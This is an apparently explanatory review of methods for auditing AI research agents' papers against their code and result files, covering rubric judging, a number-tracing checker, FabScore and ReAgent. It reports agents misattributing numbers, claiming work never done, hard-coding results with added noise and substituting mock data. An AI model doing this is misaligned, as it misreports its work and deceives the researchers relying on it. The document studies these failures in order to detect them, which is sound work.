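OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then judged each submission four times against an integrity rubric, a list of questions about whether the paper describes the work honestly. A submission passed a criterion only if it passed in at least three of the four judgements, and it failed overall if it failed any criterion. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. Among those, 90 had a paper that didn't match its code, 85 gave numbers that contradict the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent never did. Many had more than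 one of these problems.

| Agent | Passed the integrity check (of 15) | Numbers contradict the evidence | Paper and code don't match | Claims work never done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
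| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The strict rule doesn't explain the spread between agents. If passing 90% of the criteria were enough, GPT-6-Astra would have 13 passes, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would have nine each, and the other six agents would still have none. The top agent is the same model as the judge, which is a reason for caution. However, a second judge built on an Anthropic model ranked the agents' vendor groups in the same order on 30 submissions, while passing twice as many.

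### What the judge objected to

The overall verdict doesn't separate fabrication from misattribution, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through all 540 judgements criterion by criterion. After combining the four repeats, they had 2,376 verdicts on integrity criteria, of which 469 were failures.

Submissions failed most often on criteria that compare the paper with the work behind it. They failed 52% of the criteria on whether code and paper agree, 38% of those on whether numbers trace to a source, and 26% of those on whether the agent did what it claims. They rarely failed criteria aimed at cheating, with a rate of 1% for hard-coded values, which are results typed into a program instead of computed, and 1% for using someone else's code. These rates are based on the judge's findings, so cheating would also look rare if the judge couldn't detect it.

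In typical cases, a paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. One paper described a term in its physical model that the final simulation never applied. In each case, the agent had done something close to what the paper reported.

Long runs looked like a possible cause, because they leave messier records. Submissions that passed took a median of 2.3 hours, and those that failed took 9.2. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by fitting

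R_i = β₀ + β₁ log h_i + α_agent + γ_task + ε_i

where R_i is the percentage of integrity criteria that submission i passed and h_i is its running time in hours. The terms α and γ allow for differences between agents and between tasks, and ε_i is random error. Without α and γ, the coefficient β₁ was −5.21, which means that longer runs scored clearly worse. With them it shrank to −0.61, which is indistinguishable from zero. The slow agents were the careless ones, and a given agent did about as well on its long runs as on its short ones.

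### Real numbers in the wrong place

To learn where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. For each number, an annotator read the surrounding passage and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could also open other files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave the same value for the same quantity, experiment and model. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for a different quantity, experiment or model, and the annotators found no source for the remaining 6.

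Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The team deliberately oversampled numbers that its own checking program had approved, so the sample is unrepresentative. To correct for this, they weighted each number by N/n, where N is how many numbers of its kind the paper contains and n is how many of those they sampled. The weighted share of unsupported numbers that were misattributed is 81%.

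The misattributed numbers follow a few recurring patterns:

| What went wrong | What the paper reports | What the value is in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation, 0.0453, from a different run |
| Wrong model | Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | Mean relative error over three seeds | The error for one seed, or an absolute error |
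| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for a control without the encoder | The error of a version with a learned encoder, 0.1437 |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum gates | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | An encoder result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

The case in the top row closely resembles the test sentence. The value 0.0453 was really in the agent's file, but under the name rel_l2_std, where "std" stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. It also came from a different ablation run, an experiment that changes or removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. A reader can infer almost nothing about the size of an error from its standard deviation, so the comparison built on this number was meaningless.

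The lack of a source doesn't prove that the six numbers were invented. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing, without saving the results.

### Why searching for the value fails

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. Some teams already run a similar test. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) comes with a script that requires every number in the typeset paper to appear, character for character, in a source document the team has already checked. According to its documentation, the script can't detect a number that was copied correctly but attached to the wrong claim.

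Accepting an unsupported number is the error that matters most here. In the labelled samples, a search for the value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested values they knew were wrong, which they made by shifting each real number by seven units in its last decimal place. The search found 88% of these somewhere in the files.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a folder holds n results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the paper reports a value to three decimal places. There are 1,000 possible values, so the chance that at least one result matches an arbitrary one is about

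1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^n

If a run writes 2,000 results distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an invented number in that range with three decimal places has an 86% chance of matching at least one of them. A fourth decimal place lowers that chance to 18%, but a long run can easily write 20,000 numbers, which raises it back to 86%.

The same arithmetic weakens the misattribution finding. If agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, and these matched by chance as often as the deliberately wrong values did, about 47 would still have turned up in the agents' files, which is the number labelled "wrong source". The count alone therefore can't show that agents copied real values from the wrong place. Better evidence is that many of the sources are closely related to the claims. A baseline's fidelity reported for the new method, or one seed's error reported as the mean of three, looks like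 a copying mistake, whereas a gate multiplier that equals a time in seconds could easily be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say a few of the matches were with unrelated lines, but they don't give a count for each pattern. The 81% is less certain than it looks, though misattribution is probably still the more common failure in these papers.

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *RIDAR*. They examined the complete records of 300 agent runs on 50 tasks in mathematics and machine learning, using one language model to propose violations of research integrity and another to verify them. The system reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs. Two types, manipulated reporting and inflated contributions, made up 57.6% of the total, which they take as a sign that agents often misreport work they did. On 60 other runs that experts had annotated,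 87% of the system's findings were correct, and it found 83% of the violations the experts had marked. These categories cover misleading prose as well as numbers, so the result supports the general picture but doesn't confirm the share of misattributed numbers.

### A checker that reads the labels

A better test has to establish what a matching value measures. Much of the information needed already exists. Ding and colleagues describe experiment trackers, programs that log the settings, metrics and code version of each run, but point out that trackers don't force anyone to compare the log with the paper. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record events as they work, so that an auditor can recover the evidence for each claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that needs only whatever result files an agent leaves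 behind. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The program begins with the paper's LaTeX source, the text file from which software typesets the PDF. It extracts every number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It ignores plain whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. With each number it stores the surrounding 160 characters if the number is in a sentence, or the row label, column header and caption if it is in a table.

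Next the program indexes the result files. In a JSON file, which stores values under nested names, the context of a value is the chain of names leading to it. In a spreadsheet-like CSV file, it is the column header and the first fields of the row, and in a log, it is the whole line. The program skips the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in an agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also skips bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because a reported summary rarely comes from there.

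A value u in the files matches a reported value v if it rounds to v at the precision the paper uses:

|u − v| ≤ 0.5 × 10^−d

where d is the number of decimal places in the paper. The 0.0453 matches 0.045 because they differ by 0.0003 and the limit is 0.0005. For percentages the program also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804.

The program then scores each match by how many words the two contexts share. If C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the file entry's context and file path, the score is

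s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| counts the words in both sets and |C ∪ E| counts the words in at least one. Suppose the paper's context has 10 words, the entry's has 6, and they share 4. Together they contain 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 different words, so the score is 4 / (√12 × √10), or about 0.37. An entry with a long, generic context gets a lower score because it makes the union larger. The program keeps the best score among the matching entries.

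A wrong number might also land next to a plausible label by luck. To test for this, the program repeats the whole procedure with ten decoys, which are the reported value shifted up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583 the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

The p-value is 1/11 (about 0.09) if no decoy scores as high as the real value, and 2/11 (about 0.18) if exactly one does.

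Each number then receives one of three verdicts. It is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and its p is at most 0.1, which requires outscoring all ten decoys. It is "untraced" if no entry outside the bulk data matches its value, and "unattributed" if an entry matches but the score or p misses its threshold. The number in the worked example, with a score of 0.37 and a p of 1/11, is certified.

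### Two numbers from the papers

One paper reports a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files match this value, and the better match is 0.87487, under the name half_chain_entropy_bits. That name overlaps well with the paper's term, with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scores as high. The checker certifies the number, and the human annotator also called it traceable.

Another paper reports 0.1000 for an encoder working on raw sensor data. This value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best-scoring entry, with a match score of 0.11, is a setting in a training configuration. The checker leaves the number unattributed, and the annotator labelled it "wrong source".

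The second decision was close, with a score of 0.11 against a threshold of 0.12. The formula also suggests that a standard deviation reported as a mean can pass if the rest of the label fits the sentence. If one of the four shared words in the earlier example was "mean", and the entry's label had "std" there instead, the contexts would share three words out of 13. The score would fall from 0.37 to 0.26, still more than twice the threshold. The entry for the true mean wouldn't match, because it holds a different value. The decoys wouldn't help either, because the wrong value really is in the file under a plausible name.

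### How well the checker works

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels. On eight papers they set aside until the end, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

They also measured what each rule contributes. A plain search for the value accepts 208 of the 211 results. The table shows what happens as the program adds its other rules one at a time:

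| Rule | Results accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of traceable results found | Deliberately wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 100% | 72% |
| Context score is also at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 60% | 19% |
| Value also beats all ten decoys | 85 | 78 | 49% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the reduction in misattribution comes from the context score. The decoys don't improve precision on the labelled results and they lower recall somewhat, but they cut the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 19% to 1.3%. They therefore protect against numbers that an agent invented, which seem to be rare in this sample but would be a more serious problem than misattribution.

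Matching exact words also mattered. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried replacing the overlap score with a general measure of similarity in meaning, tuned to the same precision on other data. On 129 results not used for tuning, this version certified only 21, compared with 57 for the original. A measure trained on sentences works poorly on labels like rel_l2_std, which aren't ordinary language.

The checker's weakness is recall, the share of traceable numbers it finds. The 49% in the table is too high because the sample contains extra certified numbers. After weighting, recall is 39% on the development papers and 34% on the set-aside papers. On the set-aside papers, the checker settles 23% of all reported results and leaves the rest open.

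To see why the checker had missed some traceable numbers, the team looked at 37 of them. For 13, the checker had found the right entry but its score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. Six were in dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. For the other 18, a wrong entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the right one.

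### What an uncertified number means

Of the 126 results the checker didn't certify, 80 were traceable. A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would wrongly reject those 80 to catch the other 46. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that a failure to verify a number is not evidence that it is false, and that a person should review uncertified numbers.

A missing certificate is weak evidence that a result can't be traced. In the papers set aside until the end, roughly two thirds of all results were traceable after weighting, compared with 57% of the uncertified ones. That difference is too small to justify a judgement about any particular number, let alone an accusation against whoever submitted the paper.

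The rule matters even more when records are missing, as they often are. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the files or records that the instructions required. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by research agents and found too little evidence in 92 of them for a reliable check, usually because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They classed these 92 as unverifiable and calculated inconsistency rates from only the other 96. That is the right way to treat them, although the repositories with complete files may also have been produced with more care.

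A score that mixes the two categories can badly mislead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited claims from four research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST. Their headline measure is

drift rate = (D + U) / N

where D is the number of claims that a record contradicts, U is the number that nobody could verify, and N is the number of claims examined. One of the systems, InternAgent-1.5, has a drift rate of 100% in two of the three tasks on the question of whether the tested code matches the described method. That sounds like total failure. Yet D is zero in both tasks, and all 27 claims are there because records were missing. Adding up the published counts for the three systems other than XCIENTIST gives 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 unverifiable claims out of 344. Anyone who took the drift rate for an error rate would overstate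 the confirmed problems about thirteenfold. Wang and colleagues do warn readers to look at the two counts separately, and they acknowledge that XCIENTIST's advantage comes mostly from keeping better records.

### Adding a language model

A language model can interpret a label that shares no words with the sentence, so it should find more of the traceable numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same material as the annotators (the labelling guide, the passage and the three best-matching entries) and asked it to choose one of the same four labels.

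On the 129 results not used for tuning, the model recognised 91 of the 94 traceable ones, a recall of 97%. Its precision was 89%, the same as the checker's on these results. Across the full sample of 211, however, the model accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers as traceable, while the checker accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported ones. The model often seems to accept a number because a plausible entry has the right value, even if that entry belongs to another run.

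The published counts for the 129 results also show what happens when the two agree or disagree:

| Verdicts | Results | Of these, traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 52 | 51 |
| Only the language model accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Only the checker accepts | 5 | 0 |
| Neither accepts | 22 | 3 |

When both the checker and the model accept a number, it is almost certainly traceable. The five numbers that only the checker accepted were all unsupported, so the model is worth running even on numbers the checker has certified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

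A number that neither the checker nor the model accepts deserves attention first, since 19 of those 22 were unsupported. Rejection by both is far stronger evidence than a missing certificate alone, though the sample is small. It still doesn't show that the number is false, because the agent may have computed it correctly and not saved it. The two methods also aren't fully independent, because the model is given only the entries that the checker's search ranked highest.

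### From single numbers to whole papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on whole submissions. It produced results for 99 of the 135, which together contained 14,577 numbers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

They attribute this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, not to how easy their files are to read. Their evidence is that, among the numbers labelled traceable, the checker certified 50% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% for all the other agents combined. This comparison is weak because the team aimed to draw about 40% of its sample from certified numbers whichever agent had written the paper, which pulls the two percentages together. Recall must also vary between agents. If the checker found only a third of the traceable numbers in a set of papers, it couldn't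 certify 76% of all the numbers in them and be right nine times out of ten. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to clearer labels in the two OpenAI agents' result files, and the certified shares shouldn't be read as a ranking of honesty.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* passed Claude Opus 5.5 on about 90% of the integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of the agent's numbers, even though 99% of its values occur somewhere in its files. Only two or three criteria per submission covered whether numbers trace to a source, so the judge may have looked mainly at headline results, which this agent usually reports correctly. Among 14 uncertified numbers examined, some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent is less careful with minor numbers.

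All these figures come from one benchmark of computational science, and agents working in other fields may make different mistakes. Two members of the research team did all the labelling. They agreed well on the 48 numbers that both labelled, scoring 0.89 where 1 is perfect, but the score was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original answers, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The number of traceable results in the development papers may therefore be slightly too high.

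The checker also needs the paper in LaTeX and the results in text files, not in a database or binary files. It ran out of time or storage on 31 of the largest submissions. Because it ignores whole numbers, it would miss the paper that reported ten seeds when nine were run, and the one that reported 400 epochs when 320 were run. Its certificate covers only the link between a sentence and a file. If the script behind the test sentence had trained a different encoder from the one the paper describes, and had saved the error under a clear name, the checker would still certify the 0.045.

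## Comparing the paper with its code and running the code again

A checker has to read the code to find out whether the script behind the 0.045 trained the encoder that the paper describes. Reading can reveal that a dataset, a step or a whole method is missing, but it can't show that the code produced the reported number. A correct training script may have crashed, and the agent may then have made up the 0.045. Running the code again, called re-execution, would expose this by giving a different number or none.

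Running the code again can reproduce a reported number even if the code used the wrong method. Of the 96 agent-written repositories that Shen and colleagues could audit, 33 reproduced their reported results, but in eight of those 33 the code didn't match the agent's report. Elsewhere in the same collection, a report credited a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to features that estimate how likely each person was to receive a treatment. The evaluation code used a different technique, which the output alone wouldn't show.

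### How FabScore checks a claim

In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a four-stage checker that both reads code and runs it. It uses a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files and run commands.

The agent first extracts the claims by listing every number in the results tables, every figure, and every numerical result in the text of the results section. It leaves out settings, so from the test sentence it would take the 0.045 but not the three seeds.

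The second stage, static analysis, checks the paper against the repository without running any code. This settles some claims immediately. A claim fails if the paper names one dataset and the code loads another, and it passes if the code matches the description and a saved result file contains the reported value.

The agent then runs code for the claims still unresolved, using the smallest command that could settle each one. It may not edit the project's source files. If a file it needs is missing, it must try to regenerate it with the project's own scripts before drawing any conclusion.

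Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved outputs or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The data and procedure match, but the reported numbers don't |
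| No code files | The agent can't find any relevant code |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but it doesn't settle the claim |

Chen and colleagues count both "no code files" and "insufficient evidence" as unverifiable. They instruct the agent not to give a fabrication verdict based only on missing code; it has to point to something that contradicts the paper.

When a claim fails in more than one way, FabScore labels it by the earliest failure, in the order data, experiment, result. Suppose the encoder paper describes real sensor readings, but the script generates artificial ones and also has the 0.045 typed into it. FabScore would label this only as data fabrication. The rule keeps the labels consistent, but the count of fabricated results leaves out every wrong number whose data or procedure was also wrong.

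"Fabrication" covers much more here than inventing something. It includes misattribution, where the agent reports a real value from a different run, and mistakes in formulas, which would usually be considered honest errors in a human author's paper.

### What it found in 144 papers

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 AI-written papers with code. Ninety came from three automated systems: The AI Scientist, FARS and MLR-Agent (a simpler system from 2025). The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, though people could also contribute to them. Of the papers' 6,978 claims, FabScore verified 50.0%, found 28.8% unverifiable and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

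| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

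(The text of the FabScore paper gives MLR-Agent the highest claim-level rate, but the paper's own chart puts the rejected Agents4Science papers higher.)

The 11.7% fabrication rate for accepted Agents4Science papers is low partly because FabScore couldn't settle more than two thirds of their claims. Among the claims it did settle, 37% were fabricated, compared with 64% for the rejected papers. The accepted papers still did better, but by much less than the table suggests.

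FARS has by far the best record, which Chen and colleagues suggest is due to its more advanced models and more sophisticated design. It also had the smallest share of unverifiable claims, so its papers evidently came with usable code and outputs. But recent systems can still be unreliable. *Into the Unknown* tested agents from 2026 on harder problems, and the judge found mismatches between paper and code in 90 of 135 submissions.

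The older results in the table are mainly of historical interest because they come from older models. The AI Scientist papers used models such as GPT-4o, and MLR-Agent used o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by some of the same researchers, found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results about 80% of the time. This widely quoted figure describes early-2025 agents on open-ended tasks and is not an estimate for current agents.

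### What the fabrications consisted of

About four fifths of the fabricated claims (1,174 of 1,479) were experiment fabrications. A language model sorted the claims by cause, so the shares below are approximate.

In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, the code had a simulated or hard-coded value where part of the experiment should have been. One Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defining success as the share of trials that reached the goal within a set number of steps. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 without counting any trials. The noise also produced a realistic-looking margin of error. Another 24.0% of the experiment fabrications involved a wrong formula or metric, and in 18.8% the code skipped or reordered a step that the paper describes.

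Of the 99 data fabrications, 64.6% used mock data in place of the real data described in the paper. One paper claimed an improvement of 15–30% over earlier methods on real datasets. Its repository contained no such comparison, only a list of scores typed into a script, with a comment that the data was synthetic and for demonstration. This case could also have counted as an experiment fabrication, but data fabrication takes precedence under the priority rule.

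Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted a saved log or result file. A FARS paper reported a gain of about 10 percentage points for one configuration, while the project's result file recorded 2.2. Matching numbers to saved files can also catch this kind of error.

Rerunning the code exposed only about 21 result fabrications by giving a different number. It may have helped with some other verdicts, since the checking agent can also notice a wrong procedure while executing it. Still, most of what FabScore found seems to have been visible in the files without running the code. Chen and colleagues think the research agents took shortcuts when an idea was too complex for them to implement. That fits the large share of simulated components but doesn't explain why an agent would misreport a result it had saved.

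### Precision, and a clue about recall

To test the verdicts, Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 30 of the papers with two coding agents. Six researchers then examined the fabrications it reported, with two researchers judging each fabrication separately before agreeing on a verdict.

| Coding agent | Fabrications reported | Confirmed | Precision | Correct type, among those confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
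| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 144 | 142 | 98.6% | 83.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 337 | 270 | 80.1% | 92.2% |

In 54 of Codex's 67 false alarms, the researchers found the evidence insufficient, but Codex treated the claim as contradicted. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full set of papers because it had higher precision. The researchers could see FabScore's explanations while they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

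Nobody measured recall, because that would require finding every fabrication by hand. But the table lists 270 confirmed fabrications found by Codex and 142 found by Claude Code in the same 30 papers. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code missed at least 128, and its recall was at most 53%. If so, the overall rate of 21.2% is more likely too low than too high.

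A checker can also raise false alarms because its knowledge is out of date. Claude Code reviewed the code of submissions to Agents4Science, which published the reviews. One of them, *Code Audit Report* (2025), rates a submission as high risk. Two of its complaints are reasonable: the submission linked to its result files instead of including them, and it had no code for calculating the statistics in the paper. But the report also lists the code's calls to "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" as a critical problem, because it describes these models as nonexistent. The models did exist. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had tested GPT-5 two months before the date on the report, and o4-mini was one of the models behind MLR-Agent.

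FabScore can make the same mistake, because it counts a model or dataset that never existed as a fabrication. Its instructions reduce the risk by requiring that the name has never existed in the source the paper gives, which an agent can only know by looking it up.

### Claim contracts and a ban on rewriting the method

Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, a system that gives a verdict on a whole repository. It first turns each claim into a "claim contract", a structured record of the components, datasets, metrics, settings and results involved, and of where they appear in the paper. A contract for the test sentence would include the three seeds as well as the 0.045, so the checker would look for three runs.

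In its static stage, ReAgent reads the instructions, configuration files and main scripts to learn how the project works. It then opens the code relevant to the claims, links each contract to that code, and looks for missing methods and mismatched settings. For claims that require running the code, it writes down what to execute, what output to expect and what evidence to keep.

In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the runs and another carries them out. Old code often needs small repairs before it will run, so ReAgent is allowed to correct file paths or environment settings, but not to change the algorithm or the experimental method. Without this ban, an agent trying to reproduce 0.045 could keep "repairing" the encoder until it got that number, and the run would no longer test the code that the original agent submitted.

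ReAgent labels the outcome of each run as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. One report gave 32.24 for a measure of image quality, but ReAgent got only 30.66. ReAgent recorded the case as blocked, even though the gap looks like a sign of an inflated result, because it could run only the evaluation stage. The file that should have contained a trained model was actually a web page.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on the 96 auditable repositories, which all came from a single research system, AutoSOTA. (Of the 92 they had set aside as unverifiable, 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model, 10 had no source code and three had no report.) They also audited the 96 by hand, with help from language models, and found problems in 28 by comparing the code with the report. The published scores are enough to work out how many repositories each checker must have flagged:

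| Checker | Repositories flagged | Problem repositories found (of 28) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit, an adapted earlier method | 94 | 28 | 30% |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 29% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 59% |

Static-Audit has perfect recall only because it flagged almost everything. All three checkers used GPT-5.4, so ReAgent's advantage comes from how it organises the work. Two in five of ReAgent's flags are still wrong. It classified 78.1% of the 96 repositories correctly, while a checker that never flagged anything would have classified 68 of them (70.8%) correctly.

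ReAgent was better than Codex at deciding whether a repository's results could be reproduced. It agreed with the human verdict in 90.6% of cases, compared with 79.2% for Codex. In one case, Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the result. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and reproduced the result exactly. ReAgent's static stage also caught seven of the eight repositories that had the right numbers but the wrong code. ReAgent was right on both questions for about 70.8% of the repositories.

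These repositories had different problems from those FabScore found. Ten had code that departed substantially from the described method, four lacked a method altogether, and four used settings other than those reported. Seven had data leakage, where information from the test data reached the model. Only one had hard-coded results. AutoSOTA seems to improve existing research code, so its agents had less need to fake a missing component. Rates from one system are a poor guide to rates from another.

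### Mismatches that models overlook

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, measured how many known mismatches a language model can find just by reading. They collected 92 real ones from 72 papers. Users had reported 42 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the other 50 came from published attempts to reproduce a paper. In one of the 92, the paper describes adjusting a network's internal values with two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both into the range between 0 and 1. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also had GPT-5 plant 543 artificial mismatches in real code to extend the test beyond computer science, bringing the total to 635.

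They count only mismatches that change the method, not ordinary bugs or default settings that a user can change to match the paper. This target is narrower than FabScore's, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and had to list the discrepancies between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial discrepancies, probably in part because it had created them.

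The hardest cases were those where the paper leaves out an important step in the code. A step that appears only in the paper is easier to notice, because the model can check each step the paper describes against the code. To find a step the paper omits, the model has to decide which of thousands of lines of code are important enough that the paper should have mentioned them.

Models also did worse on long inputs, and most did worst on the newest papers, which weren't in their training data. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper and supplied only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as they had with both. The models could use summaries in the project's files, but they may also have memorized some of the papers. A paper that an agent has just written won't be in the checker's training data, so the published recall may overstate how well a checker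 would do on it.

The models were more reliable when they reported a discrepancy than when they reported none. In 20 papers that Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked closely, 94.6% of the discrepancies that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, as were 88.0% of those that GPT-5 reported. A reported discrepancy is therefore well worth checking, but an empty list is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

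Newer work has improved recall considerably. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, divide the task among several agents that search in both directions. Some take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, and others take notable steps from the code and look for them in the paper. These are the results on the 92 real mismatches with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
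| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents searching both ways | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Simply adding agents raises recall but produces many false alarms. Some arise when a paper describes a method in general terms and the agent reading the code assumes a more specific version, then reports a mismatch. Dude has the agents exchange questions for up to two rounds so the agent with the paper can correct these assumptions. Other false alarms come from trivial code that no paper would mention, and Dude filters these out based on the paper's topic. For example, a quantization step, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory, is essential in a paper on compressing models but a side issue in most others.

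Liu and colleagues used a different model to decide which answers count as correct, so the fair comparison is with their own single agent, not with the earlier 46.7%. Dude's agents also sort claims into the same six categories that SciCoQA uses, which suits them to this test. But Dude still did better than the single agent on 20 recent conference papers outside the dataset. It reported 45 real discrepancies and three false ones, while the single agent reported 29 real and three false. Dude used only about 7% more text than the single agent.

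### How close a rerun has to come

Rerunning code is simplest when a task has its own official scoring program. The audit in *ScientistOne* runs each submitted solution through that program again and compares the new score with the one in the paper. Most research has no such program, and training a neural network twice rarely gives exactly the same result. FabScore's instructions set no numerical limit on how far a rerun can differ, so the coding agent has to decide whether, for example, an encoder rerun that gives 0.047 has reproduced the 0.045.

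One solution is to ask the people who wrote the code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had authors fill in a checklist before an agent examined their work. For each table and figure, the authors gave the command to run, the expected output and running time, and how much the result might vary. This takes little effort, but an author who doubts that a result will reproduce can declare a wide tolerance for it.

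Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, base the tolerance on repeated runs. They write the result of a rerun as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average result of the experiment done exactly as described, D is the shift caused by departing from that description, and ε is random variation between runs. Averaging more runs reduces ε but leaves D untouched. If the code trains the wrong encoder, running it a hundred times will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

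Five people each reproduced every result on separate servers. If x̄ is the mean of their five values and s the standard deviation, a number counts as compatible if it lies within r of x̄, where

r = max(2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 × |x̄|)

The first term gives a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new result 95% of the time if the runs are independent and their results roughly follow a bell curve. The factor 2.776 is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The second term allows a difference of 1% even when all five runs give the same result.

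Suppose five repetitions of the encoder experiment give mean errors of 0.044, 0.045, 0.046, 0.047 and 0.048. Their mean is 0.046 and their standard deviation is 0.0016, so r is about 0.0048 and the interval runs from 0.0412 to 0.0508. The reported 0.045 is compatible with these results, but 0.061 is well outside the interval. The new encoder's error in reference 12, 0.043, is also compatible, so a difference of 0.002 between the two encoders could easily be chance.

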